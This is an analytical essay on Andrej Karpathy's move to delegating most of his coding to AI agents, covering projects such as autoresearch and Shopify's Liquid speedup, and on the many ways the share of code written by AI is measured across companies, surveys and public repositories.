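In October, Karpathy thought the models relied too much on remembered code, while Zvi Mowshowitz thought they responded too weakly to correction. According to Karpathy's January notes, an agent that had written 1,000 bloated lines would cut them to 100 as soon as he asked whether there was a simpler way. Neither explanation of these faults fits that very well, since the model could evidently write the short version and accepted the correction at once. But Karpathy had to notice the problem and ask, because his standing instructions had not prevented it.

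He also remained concerned about reliability. In October he had argued that a system that works 90% of the time needs much more work before anyone can rely on it, and in January he was still reading the code that mattered. He had earlier accused the industry of pretending that the models' work was amazing, and he now predicted more "AI hype productivity theater" alongside the real improvements. He still valued agents for languages and subjects he did not know well, one of the few uses he had recommended in October.

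He did not revise his larger claims about agents in the notes. He had told Patel that agents could not replace an employee, partly because "You can't just tell them something and they'll remember it." Nothing in the notes suggests that this had changed, and his comparison with a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev" described the agents' mistakes rather than their fitness for a job. He had said "they just don't work" about agents as employees. The Decoder set that quote beside the January notes and concluded that he had completely reversed course, which is true only of how he wrote code.

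He also did not revise his estimate that such agents were about a decade away. A "feel the AGI" moment is a reaction to watching a program work, and he attached no date to it. He did not say whether agents had improved at writing code that nobody has written before, the weakness he had given Patel as a reason for his long timelines. He did not mention nanochat, the project where he had found that weakness, in the notes.

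## What Karpathy did with agents after January 2026

In his January notes, Karpathy gave a ratio but named no project. Over the next ten months, he described several jobs he had given to agents, usually in enough detail to show what he asked for and what he got back.

### A camera dashboard in half an hour

On 25 February 2026, Karpathy posted on X about a small weekend project. He wanted a web page for his home cameras, with a vision model analysing the video on his DGX Spark, a desktop computer Nvidia sells for running AI models. gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* reproduces his request. He gave the agent the computer's address and password and asked it to log in, install the software that runs the model, download the model and measure its performance, build a basic dashboard, test everything, set it up as a permanent service and write him a report.

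The agent worked for about 30 minutes, solved the problems it ran into without Karpathy's help, and delivered a finished system. Karpathy said this would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

This work probably involved little new code. The agent mostly had to install existing programs and get them to work together, which is slow for a person because each one can fail in its own way. It could do every step by typing commands, and Karpathy could judge the result by opening the page. If the agent had made a mistake, he would have lost some time on a computer he owned.

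In the same post he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he allowed for "a number of asterisks", as quoted in Willison (2026). He credited better models, which stayed coherent for longer and kept going through large tasks. The claim that agents basically didn't work before December is too strong even by his own account. He wrote in his January notes that agents did 20% of his coding in November, and in April he described the agents of 2025 as helpful tools that sometimes made a mess he had to edit.

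He also wrote that agents still needed a person's direction, judgement, taste and oversight, and that they did best on well-specified tasks with testable results. Asked how beginners would fare, he said people go faster if they understand what the agent is doing for them: "It's not magic, it's delegation." In another reply quoted by gu-log, he said the goal was to put agents into longer loops and "remove yourself as the bottleneck". A month earlier, in January, he had advised people to watch agents like a hawk when working on code they care about. Both pieces of advice can be right, but his attention had clearly moved from supervising agents to arranging work so that they needed less supervision.

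### Autoresearch

In March Karpathy went back to nanochat, the project on which agents had been no use to him in October. He published a small program called autoresearch, with a mock-historical introduction about a future in which swarms of agents do all research and the code is in its "10,205th generation". The idea of autoresearch is to give an agent a small but real setup for training a language model and let it experiment overnight (Karpathy, 2026). The setup is a simplified version of nanochat that runs on one GPU.

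The person writes the agent's instructions and leaves the Python code alone. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It edits the training code, for example by changing the model's structure, the optimizer or the batch size.
2. It runs the code, which trains a new model for five minutes.
3. It reads the model's score on a set of validation text, meaning text kept out of the training.
4. If the score has improved, it keeps the edit as a commit, a saved version of the code. If not, it discards the edit and goes back to the last good version.

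The five-minute limit allows about 12 experiments an hour, or roughly 100 in a night, according to Garry's List. It also makes the comparison between experiments fair. A larger model usually learns more from each batch of text but gets through fewer batches in five minutes, so a change that slows training has to improve learning enough to make up for the lost batches.

The score is called bits per byte, and lower is better. It measures how badly the validation text surprises the model:

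bits per byte = −(log₂ *p*₁ + log₂ *p*₂ + … + log₂ *p*ₙ) / *B*

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, and *B* is the length of the text in bytes. Suppose the next word is "discounts", which takes up nine bytes. A model that treats it as one token and gives it a probability of 1/512 scores 9 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A model that splits it into "discount" and "s" and gives them probabilities of 1/128 and 1/4 scores 7 + 2 = 9 bits, which is also 1 bit per byte. Measured per token, the second model would look twice as good, at 4.5 bits against 9, although it predicted the word no better. Because the score is divided by bytes, the agent can't improve it just by cutting the text into smaller tokens.

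Karpathy let an agent run for two days. It carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped, Fortune (2026) reported. One GPU running five-minute trials could complete only 576 in 48 hours, so this run was probably not limited to that setup. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster.

That last test matters because two runs of the same code can score slightly differently, so among 700 attempts some useless changes will look like improvements by luck. Others may help a small model during a short run but do nothing for a bigger one. An 11% gain on a larger model suggests that many of the changes were real improvements, though it doesn't show that all 20 were. If they contributed equally, each accounted for about half a per cent. A person could have found any one of them, but few people would run 35 experiments for each gain of that size.

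Checking a proposed change takes far less computing than finding it. In his March interview on the podcast *No Priors*, Karpathy speculated that many strangers could therefore lend their computers to the search, as volunteers once did for SETI@home, which looked for radio signals from other civilizations. Nobody would have to trust the strangers, because one could rerun whatever they sent in. *The End of Coding* records his suggestion that such a swarm might outdo the leading laboratories.

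Autoresearch outperformed Karpathy's own tuning despite his two decades of experience, according to a summary of the interview on daily.dev. The summary describes the work as optimizing hyperparameters, the settings a person normally chooses before training, such as the step size. This is less of a reversal than it first appears, because the agent only had to lower one number, bits per byte, which doesn't measure whether the code fits Karpathy's design or whether students can follow it. Tuning an existing program also requires little genuinely new code, which he had found models bad at writing in October. Still, this was useful AI research on the same project, and an agent did it for two days without him.

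### Tobi Lütke speeds up Liquid

Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, tried autoresearch soon after its release. He first ran it overnight on a model that used internal company data, Fortune reported. He then adapted it to ordinary software. Liquid is Shopify's open-source template engine, which produces web pages by combining a layout with data such as a product's name and price. Lütke created it in 2005, and hundreds of people have worked on it since.

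His version needed a file of instructions for the agent and a script that first ran Liquid's 974 tests. The agent discarded any edit that broke a test. If all the tests passed, the script ran a benchmark that measured how long Liquid took to read and render a real Shopify theme and how many objects it created in memory, according to DEV Community.

Two days later Lütke had a pull request with 93 commits from around 120 experiments. Liquid was 53% faster on the benchmark and created 61% fewer objects. One change Willison lists replaced a general pattern search with a direct search for particular bytes, which cut template-reading time by about 12%. Another stored the text for whole numbers from 0 to 999 in advance, which saved 267 conversions each time the page was rendered. These techniques were familiar, but in 20 years nobody had gone through the code patiently enough to apply them all.

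Willison called the improvement "truly impressive" and thought it would have been impossible without the tests. The tests made it reasonable to let an agent change old software that many shops rely on. Passing them doesn't mean every shop will become 53% faster, because the benchmark used one theme, and an agent with a single benchmark will favour whatever that theme does often. Willison also drew attention to Lütke's job. Someone who runs a company of more than 7,500 people rarely gets an uninterrupted afternoon to program, but an agent can keep working while its user is in a meeting.

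### "Probably since December"

In the *No Priors* interview, released on 20 March, Karpathy said that he hadn't "typed like a line of code probably since December" and that he thought most people hadn't noticed the change, as Fortune (2026) reported. Taken literally, this conflicts with his January notes, in which he was still editing code in an IDE and put edits and touch-ups at 20%. Perhaps he stopped editing in February and later misremembered the date, or perhaps he no longer counted small corrections as typing code. The remark is good evidence that he wrote almost no code by hand by March, but weaker evidence of when that began.

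Karpathy said he was directing agents for 16 hours a day, and he jokingly described his state of mind as a "psychosis". When an agent failed, he tended to blame himself for giving it poor instructions or an inadequate memory tool, which he called a "skill issue" in a transcript on Versolexis. Better instructions do often help, but someone who treats every failure as their own fault will have trouble discovering what the tool can't do.

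In January Karpathy had worked with a few sessions and thought the enthusiasm for swarms was excessive. Now he held up Peter Steinberger, the creator of the agent program OpenClaw, as a model. Steinberger keeps a screen full of agents working on about ten copies of his projects, each busy for around 20 minutes at a time. How many agents one person can use this way depends on how long each result takes to deal with:

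agents kept busy = (running time + attention time) / attention time

If a programmer needs four minutes to check a result and write the next request, and each task takes an agent 20 minutes, six agents are enough to keep the programmer fully occupied, because (20 + 4) / 4 = 6. If reading the code properly raises the four minutes to 20, the number drops to two. So anyone running ten agents at once on such tasks either has a little over two minutes for each result or has found another way to check the work. Karpathy's stated aim was to get more agents running for longer "without your involvement", which requires automatic checks as good as those in autoresearch.

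In February, Karpathy also bought a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, to experiment with "claws", his name for agents that run continuously on a person's own machine, take messages and carry out scheduled tasks. Willison quotes him as being "a bit sus'd" about OpenClaw. He preferred the look of a smaller alternative whose core was about 4,000 lines of code, few enough for him to understand and audit. By March he had a claw called Dobby, after the Harry Potter house-elf, that controlled his home's lights, blinds, security cameras and pool, which had previously needed six separate apps, according to Business News Orange County (2026). He had built it with a few prompts.

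After all this experience, he still found the models very uneven. He said working with one was like talking to a brilliant PhD student who had programmed all their life and a 10-year-old at the same time. He also said the models' jokes had hardly improved.

### The Sequoia talk

A month later, on 20 April, Karpathy spoke in San Francisco at *AI Ascent*, an event for founders and researchers hosted by the investment firm Sequoia. He published a written version of the talk on his blog. A model produced the text from the recording and Karpathy read it through for errors, so the wording is not always his.

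He told the audience that he had been on a break in December, with more time than usual. He noticed that the latest models' code "just came out fine", asked for more, and it still came out fine. In the version of the talk in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he says, "I couldn't remember the last time I corrected it", and then that he trusted the system more and more. A less edited transcript, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, continues, "And then I was vibe coding".

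The missing remark changes the meaning because someone who accepts code without studying it will seldom correct anything, whether or not the code is good. Karpathy's growing trust therefore only partly reflects the quality of the agents, though it does show that the programs ran well enough for him to keep going. What he was building also matters, since he said December had sent him into endless side projects, with a folder "extremely full with random things".

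In the same talk he distinguished vibe coding from agentic engineering, which is more careful. Vibe coding "raises the floor", meaning that almost anyone can now make some software. Agentic engineering means working faster while keeping professional standards, so engineers can't excuse a security hole by saying that an agent wrote the code. They agree on a detailed specification with the agent, supervise its plan, read its changes, write tests and limit what it may access.

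When programming neural networks, he no longer remembered whether a library calls an argument `dim` or `axis`, because agents could handle that. But he thought a programmer must still know that some operations give a new view of the same stored numbers and others make a copy, since needless copies waste memory. A programmer who didn't know this might not think to ask an agent about memory use.

Karpathy thought companies should test for this skill when hiring. Instead of setting small puzzles, they could ask a candidate to build a secure Twitter clone with agents, then have ten Codex agents try to break it. A candidate who accepted whatever the agents produced would presumably do badly. He also expected agents to make the best people far more than ten times as productive, though he offered no measurement.

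"Right now the agents are like interns", he said in April. In October he had said that agents could not yet be like interns. He now had them fill in details while a person stayed in charge of design and taste, and he admitted that looking at their code sometimes gave him "a heart attack". He also gave the example that a leading model can reorganize a program of 100,000 lines, yet when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, it may recommend walking because the car wash is so close.

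He attributed this unevenness partly to what a computer can check and partly to what laboratories choose to train for. Both favour code, but not everything around it. He had built MenuGen, a web app that adds pictures of the dishes to a photographed restaurant menu, and found the programming easier than putting it online. Hosting, logins, payments and the web address each had settings pages designed for a person to click through. The camera dashboard had needed none of these. As a test of progress, he suggested that one should be able to type "build MenuGen" and find it on the internet without touching anything else.

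By then he thought that MenuGen should not exist. He had seen someone give Google's Gemini a photograph of a menu and ask it to draw the dishes onto the picture. Gemini did this in one step, so for some jobs it may be best for agents to write no code.

### Seven hours and 45,000 lines

After he joined Anthropic in May, Karpathy wrote that his own demand for software was growing. He listed dashboards, explanations, single-use apps, and an experiment tracker built for just one project. Few of these would have been worth a programmer's time before. That summer, purely for fun, he had Claude Opus 5 write 5,500 lines of code to render the opening of *The Lord of the Rings* in 3D, which took about two hours and cost about $10, according to Enterprise DNA's *Andrej Karpathy's next-gen benchmark moment*.

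In late November he presented a much larger project, a data map of the United States in the style of the strategy game *Civilization*. It took seven hours of running Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and came to 45,000 lines. According to O’Shei (2026), in *Coding agents compress messy ETL into a single shift*, the agent collected public data from 31 federal agencies, including the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It had to fit all the data onto one grid of 25-kilometre hexagons. O’Shei estimates that writing the code to connect so many sources would normally take weeks.

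The program is more than five times as long as nanochat, which took Karpathy over a month. Line count is a poor measure of a program's value, but it affects how long review takes. The agent produced more than 100 lines a minute. Reading the whole program at 500 lines an hour would take 90 hours, so Karpathy can't have read it all while the agent was writing it.

Karpathy noted that Claude had mistakenly dropped a few states and territories, which O'Shei described as happening "quietly". The omission is easy to see when looking at that part of the map. O'Shei was more worried about the numbers, because it is hard to check whether every county's figure still matches its government source.

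Agencies often publish figures by county, and county borders don't match the map's hexagons. A common solution is to split each county's total among the hexagons in proportion to area. Suppose a county has 90,000 inhabitants, with two-thirds of its land in one hexagon and a third in the next. The program assigns 60,000 people to the first and 30,000 to the second. If nearly everyone lives in a town in the smaller part, both numbers are badly wrong, but the map still looks reasonable. A test that the hexagons add up to the national population would catch a missing state but not this error. To find it, someone has to think of comparing the map with more detailed data, which may not be worth the trouble for a map made in an afternoon and evening.

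### Projects with little to break

Most of Karpathy's projects after January were new and personal. He had no old code to preserve or colleagues to consult, and if Dobby closed the wrong blinds, he was the one affected. He could also check most of the projects by running them. He could see whether the dashboard showed his cameras, and autoresearch scored its own attempts. The map was harder to check this way. So was a personal wiki, another of his spring projects, which an agent compiles from articles he has read, because a summary can misstate its source without causing a software error.

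Delegating most of the work makes the most sense under these conditions, which is partly why his reports are believable. They are much weaker evidence about work on a company's ten-year-old billing system. Lütke's work on Liquid comes closest to that case, and it depended on tests that people had been adding for years. MenuGen was the only one of Karpathy's own projects that took money from strangers. Its coding agent tried to match payments to customers by email address, although a customer may log in with one address and pay with another.

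## The view that agents now write nearly all code, and what the percentages measure

Karpathy said he still did a fifth of his coding himself in December, though only to make corrections. Around the same time, several other programmers said they no longer wrote any code.

Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, said in January 2026 that agents had written 100% of his code for more than two months. "I don't even make small edits by hand", he wrote, as quoted in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*. He had shipped 22 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. He expected most of the industry to see similar numbers in the coming months. By August, 虎嗅网 had run a headline about one of his talks saying he had declared that programming was being solved.

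Fortune (2026) reported that an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon" gave the same figure, saying "100%, I don't write code anymore". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said at Davos that month that some of his engineers only edited what the model wrote. He also thought AI might be six to twelve months from handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That is a much bigger claim, because much of an engineer's work isn't writing code.

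*November Inflection* (2026), published on the website of Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, quotes another account, from the programmer Adam Tornhill: "Sometime in late 2025, I wrote my final lines of code." Tornhill had been programming for almost four decades and didn't realize at the time that he was stopping. He has shipped plenty of code since then, but agents wrote it under his direction.

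Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave almost the same numbers as Karpathy, saying that agents had gone from writing 20% of people's code to 80% during December. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) presents the 80% as a share of OpenAI's own code and reports Brockman adding that it is "hard to know what percent is not" the work of AI. His 80% is therefore probably an impression rather than a count.

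Apart from Tornhill, all of these people work for companies that sell coding agents. They also still decide what to build and tell the agents to build it, so their claim covers only the writing of the code. A share of 100% is clearer than Karpathy's 80%, which could vary depending on whether one counts lines, commits or characters. If Cherny types no code himself, agents wrote all of it by any of these measures.

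### What the companies count

Anthropic has published the most carefully defined figure, which counts lines of code merged to production. (To merge a change is to add it to the shared version of the code.) According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

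Anthropic's leaders have also estimated 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. The company considers its 80% conservative, because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because other software generated some of the rest. Cherny said in January that Claude wrote "pretty much 100% of our code". He may have meant only his own team, since the company-wide figure four months later was lower.

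The choice between counting merged lines and counting all code mattered much more in 2025. That March, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. About seven months later, he told Salesforce head Marc Benioff that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had also talked to Anthropic employees, disagreed. Its *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company's average at about 50% of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all code, with throwaway scripts included. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish a figure and say precisely what it included, which the footnote to the 2026 figure largely does.

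Even when the share is well defined, the amount of code people still write also depends on total output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If an engineer merged one unit of code per day in 2024, almost all of it handwritten, the 2026 figure would be eight units. Claude's 80% would leave 1.6 units from other sources, which is more than the engineer's total in 2024. If Claude's true share is 90%, the remainder is 0.8 units, slightly less than the 2024 total.

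Anthropic's engineers probably type much less code now, since the code not credited to Claude includes automatically generated code and lines by Claude that the company couldn't trace. One employee said in May that they hadn't written any code for about five months. But the agent share could have risen from almost nothing to 80% without people writing less code, if agents added four lines for every line people wrote.

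Google has reported its share for longer. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn and 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). Engineers must approve this code before Google uses it. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) still cited the April figure in late October.

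Google's 25% figure dates from before most programmers had agents, so it must have been largely suggestions that programmers accepted. If Google still counts those, its 75% figure covers every kind of AI and can't be compared with a figure for agents alone. By April, Pichai had described the company's way of working as "truly agentic", but he gave no separate number for agents.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that Codex accounts for 99.8% of the output tokens that the company's staff generate each week. The figure compares Codex with OpenAI's other AI tools, and it includes work by the legal, finance and recruiting departments. It doesn't count anything people typed themselves, so it would be the same if OpenAI's engineers still wrote half of their code by hand.

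For the average OpenAI worker, Codex's share is lower, at a little over 85%. The two figures differ because heavy users count for more in the total. Suppose one employee generates a million tokens, all of them with Codex, and another generates 1,000, of which 700 come from Codex. The average of their two shares is 85%, but Codex produced 99.97% of all the tokens. Similarly, a few engineers who run many agents can raise the agents' share of a company's code even if most of their colleagues change their habits only a little.

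Microsoft's best-known figure dates from April 2025, when chief executive Satya Nadella estimated that software had written perhaps 20% to 30% of the code in the company's repositories.

### One feature, several percentages

Karpathy gave no unit at all, which matters because the same work can produce very different percentages. Suppose the web shop's programmer adds gift cards to the site. She writes 20 lines herself and an agent writes 400:

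agent share of lines = agent lines / (agent lines + human lines) = 400 / 420 ≈ 95%

A better agent might have done the same job in 40 lines:

agent share of lines = 40 / 60 ≈ 67%

The programmer wrote the same amount in both cases, and the shop got the same gift cards, but the agent that wrote cleaner code has the lower share. Tenfold differences like this do occur, as when an agent would cut 1,000 lines to 100 at Karpathy's request. If the programmer notices the bloat and asks the agent to remove it, that may be her most useful work of the day. The request adds nothing to her line count, but it lowers the agent's share from 95% to 67%.

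Other units give different percentages for the same afternoon, and all of them are correct. If the agent's 400 lines arrive in two commits and the programmer's 20 lines in three, the agent made 40% of the commits. If she spent an hour writing requests and reading the agent's code, and two hours on her own 20 lines, working with the agent took 33% of her time.

Corrections also make the percentage ambiguous. Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and the programmer then rewrites 20. The agent's share is 80% if each line is credited to whoever last changed it, and 100% if each line is credited to whoever first wrote it. Karpathy's December ratio could describe this case.

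Karpathy's November ratio counted autocomplete as manual work, which can make the rise in AI-written code look larger. In a hypothetical example, agents wrote 20 of every 100 lines in November, autocomplete supplied 50 and Karpathy typed 30, while in December agents wrote 80 and he typed 20. The AI share rose from 20% to 80% by his method, but only from 70% to 80% if accepted autocomplete suggestions count as AI code.

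I think the larger jump better describes what changed for Karpathy, because giving an agent a task and reading the result is very different work from checking a suggestion every few seconds. But that jump is a poor measure of how much more of his code came from a model.

It is also tempting to read an agent share of 80% as a fivefold increase in output. That would follow if the programmer kept writing as much as before and every line were equally valuable:

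total output = human output / (1 − agent share) = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

At 90%, the same formula gives 10. Redwood Research guessed that the real gain at Anthropic would be less than twofold even at 90%, because agents make it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value. A reader, who would be surprised by a gain of less than fourfold if agents really wrote 90% of merged code, objected that engineers are still responsible for the quality of what they merge. The objection is a good one for merged code, but somebody has to check that code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms and found that agents made coding more productive without an equal increase in finished software, partly because code review became a bottleneck.

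### How many developers made the same switch

Surveys from January can't confirm Karpathy's guess that a double-digit percentage of engineers were switching to agents as he had. JetBrains Research (2026), part of a company that sells AI programming tools, found that 90% of developers regularly used at least one AI tool at work and 74% had adopted AI tools made for programming. But these figures include people who do little more than accept an occasional suggestion.

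Around the same time, Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, polled 5,000 developers on a more useful question, how much of their code they wrote by hand. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* contradicts itself on the result, first saying that 44% wrote less than 10% of their code by hand and later that 44% wrote more than 90% by hand. The first version would mean that far more developers had made the same change as Karpathy than he guessed, while the second would leave the question open.

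The best test of this view is a survey reported in JetBrains Research's *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked more than 15,000 professional developers what percentage of the code they had produced for work in the past month agents had fully generated, what percentage they had written themselves with some AI assistance, and what percentage they had written without any. Unlike most of the company figures, these categories separate autocomplete from agents.

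On average, developers said that agents fully generated 47% of their code, and that they themselves wrote 38% with some assistance and 27% with none. These averages add up to 112% because developers chose from broad ranges, such as 21% to 40%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. If all three averages are too high in the same proportion, the actual agent share is about 42%.

About 22% of developers said that agents generated more than 80% of their code. An answer of exactly 80%, the figure Karpathy gave, would fall into the range below, so the proportion of developers at his level or higher is probably somewhat larger. JetBrains also grouped developers by their habits. The group that relied most on agents made up 31% of the total, and agents wrote an average of 84% of its code.

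So Karpathy's guess of double digits was right, at least by the summer. Even in Europe, where developers relied on agents much less than in China, Japan and South Korea, about 16% said agents produced more than 80% of their code. The survey doesn't show how many had passed 80% by January, when he made the guess, and agent use was growing quickly in the months between. The answers are also estimates from memory, and neither "code that you produced" nor Karpathy's ratio specifies a unit.

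Cherny's prediction that most of the industry would soon see numbers like his looks worse. Four to six months later, 90% of professional developers were using agents at work at least once a week and 68% every day, according to JetBrains Research (2026), but most of them still wrote a good deal of code themselves. Even among people who mainly used Claude Code, Cherny's own product, only about 32% had agents write more than 80% of their code, compared with 42% of those who mainly used Codex. JetBrains suspects the share is lower for Claude Code because it has become so popular that advanced users of agents no longer make up most of its users.

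The agents' share of code also varied with the kind of work. Developers who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript reported average agent shares of 54% to 55%, while those who mainly use C or C++ still wrote 38% of their code without any AI. Senior developers were more likely than juniors to have agents write most of their code, and about a quarter of seniors put the agents' share above 80%. This fits Karpathy's case and is evidence against the idea that people use agents heavily because they can't program.

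### Signatures in public code

Surveys depend on what people remember, but some agents' contributions are recorded in the commits themselves. Claude Code can add a line to a commit's description naming Claude as a co-author, and anyone can search public repositories for such lines. In February 2026, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026) put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4% and projected that it would exceed 20% of daily commits by the end of the year.

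Claude Code's share of public commits grew from about 0.7% in the last days of September 2025 (180,000 of the week's 27.7 million) to 4.5% in the week of 16 March 2026 (2.6 million of 57.8 million), according to Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits* (2026). All AI coding tools together accounted for about 5%.

These shares are far below the 47% in the JetBrains survey, partly because many agents leave no signature. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of evidence, including account names, commit messages and the configuration files that agents read. In their October 2025 data, they found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code. Searching only for the agent's own account, as most earlier studies did, would have found 28,154 of them, about 3%.

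Their own count is also a minimum. In an earlier dataset, the editor Cursor left configuration files in nearly 29,000 projects but no identifiable commits. Codex was the largest agent by pull requests but barely appeared in commits, while Claude Code was the largest by commits but hardly appeared in pull requests. A researcher could therefore conclude that either agent was far ahead, depending on whether they counted commits or pull requests.

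Public repositories also differ from the work that developers do for an employer, most of which is private. A signature on a commit doesn't show whether the agent wrote one line of it or all of them.

More recent figures are for pull requests. According to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), 17.5% of the public pull requests that people and programs opened on GitHub in a day at the end of November 2026 carried Claude Code's mark. In a separate sample of 1,990 recent pull requests, 17.8% carried some agent's mark. O'Laughlin and colleagues had forecast a similar share, 20%, but of commits. A pull request can contain one commit or dozens, so the two shares needn't be close.

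For someone in Karpathy's position, a project's age may matter more than the overall average. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) studied about 12,800 projects that began after August 2025 and already had at least 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. They found traces of agents in 72% to 76% of them, compared with 26% to 33% of older projects. Among projects that used agents, the median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in new projects and 10% in old ones. In the top quarter of new projects, the share was about 75% or more.

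An 80% share is therefore not rare in new projects, at least when measured by commits. But many of these projects are tools for AI agents, so their developers are probably keener on agents than most developers are.

### What a comparable figure would need

Comparing how Karpathy coded in November and December would require the history of a project he worked on in both months. Each line would need a label showing whether he typed it, accepted it from autocomplete or got it from an agent, and another if he later changed it. The count should leave out code he soon threw away, because an agent can make ten attempts at a feature before its user keeps one. This would establish where his lines came from, but an agent's share would still rise if it wrote more lines than necessary.

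One remedy is to count finished tasks and weight each by the time a skilled person would need without AI. The gift cards would then count the same whether the agent wrote 400 lines or 40. The research group Epoch AI has tried something similar with the public repository of OpenAI's Codex, using language models to estimate how much human effort each contribution would have taken. It treats the results only as an upper limit on the time AI saved. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or built it differently, and a long contribution isn't necessarily valuable.

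The measure also needs a rule for tasks that a person specifies, an agent carries out and the person then corrects. The simplest is to compare how long the person spent with how long they would have needed alone:

remaining human share = time spent with the agent / time needed without it

If the gift cards took the programmer three hours and would have taken her six by hand, she still did half of the work, even though the agent wrote 95% of the lines. She can time the three hours, but the six are a guess unless somebody randomly assigns similar tasks to be done with or without AI.

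## The view that delegated code costs more than it seems

A figure like Karpathy's 80% describes code around the time people merge it. The critics' main complaint is about the years afterwards, when somebody has to fix and extend a program that nobody on the team wrote. Addy Osmani, a software engineer who writes about AI coding, replied to Karpathy's notes within the week in *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*. He had made much the same switch to agents on his own side projects, but he found the work very different in large existing programs, especially ones that a team shares.

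### The last fifth

Osmani had written earlier about a "70% problem", in which AI got a program most of the way and left people to finish it. He now accepts a figure of 80% or more for some projects. Karpathy's remaining 20% was his own edits and touch-ups, while Osmani's is the work of turning a running prototype into software that strangers can depend on, which has to be secure and handle real data from many users. He thinks this work takes patience and either learning in depth or hiring engineers.

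*Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* (Laycock, 2026) describes a week in which Laycock's colleagues at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, let agents write all the code for an airline application. They finished about 80% of it. The application ran, but the build was often red, meaning automated checks on the shared code were failing. When the build is red most of the time, people stop looking at it and miss the next real failure.

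The team was pushing agents to the limit, so its failing build is poor evidence about a programmer who supervises two or three sessions. Even if the objection is right, agents still save much of the time. Suppose the easy part of a project takes fifty days by hand and the hard part another fifty. If agents finish the easy part in five days and don't help with the rest, the project takes 55 days instead of 100. That is a large saving, but less than anyone who saw the prototype on day five would have expected.

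### Comprehension debt

Osmani also describes a lapse of his own. Claude built a feature he had been putting off for days, the tests passed, and he skimmed the code and merged it. Three days later he couldn't explain how it worked.

He calls this comprehension debt, the problems that later come from relying on code that nobody on the project understands. Osmani's *Comprehension Debt* (2026) describes it as a growing gap between how much code a system contains and how much of it any person understands. Osmani credits the term to Jeremy Twei, though Sanglé-Ferrière's *The real problem with AI coding* (2025) had already credited it to Jason Gorman.

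The debt builds up because a junior engineer with an agent can produce code faster than a senior engineer can check it. Before agents, seniors could read code faster than juniors could write it, and the team learned how the program worked by reading one another's changes. Osmani (2026) reports in *Agentic Code Review* that the analytics company Faros AI followed 22,000 developers and found that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31% as teams used more AI. He warns that Faros sells products for this market.

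On this view, delegated code causes trouble later, when someone needs to change it. Osmani retells a case from the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey in which a student team, by week seven, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something else, and no one could explain why the program was designed as it was. Storey (2026) suggests that teams require at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships.

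Some professional teams instead have AI repair code they don't understand. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says that when a bug appears in such code, the team gives it to AI to analyse and fix, then runs regression tests to check that everything that used to work still does. The study describes this as bypassing the debt, since the team understands no more than before and depends more on the agent. The team loses little if agents can keep repairing the code, but a great deal if they get stuck on a fault that is costing money by the hour.

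Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much understanding people lose when a chat model helps them write code. Their 35 participants, who were students, academics and professional developers, each wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with the model's help. The researchers then planted four errors in each piece, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the participants to find them. They also gave the participants a third piece they had never seen, with five errors.

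| Code | Average time to write | Average time searching for errors | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24 min 41 s | 2 min 3 s | 88.5% |
| Written with the chat model | 14 min 31 s | 2 min 33 s | 80% |
| Never seen before | – | 4 min 8 s | 66.9% |

Using the model saved participants ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching, but they overlooked 20% of the errors in that code, against 11.5% in their own, and a single overlooked error can easily take up ten minutes. The gap would probably be wider in ordinary work, because these were single methods that participants had finished earlier in the same session. They had also put them together from a chat window, which takes more involvement than handing the job to an agent. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which students who built a website with a coding agent recalled much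 less about their own code than students who used a chatbot.

The last row of the table supports the opposing view. These people knew that the one short method they were reviewing contained errors, and they still missed a third of them. A reviewer who gets hundreds of lines from a colleague, without knowing whether they contain errors, is unlikely to do better. Reading code catches some mistakes, but it has never guaranteed that the reader understood the code. Ten participants admitted to checking the model's code only superficially. One said, "Tests pass, zap, done", and added that this was a problem for their future self.

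### "Coding is NOT solved"

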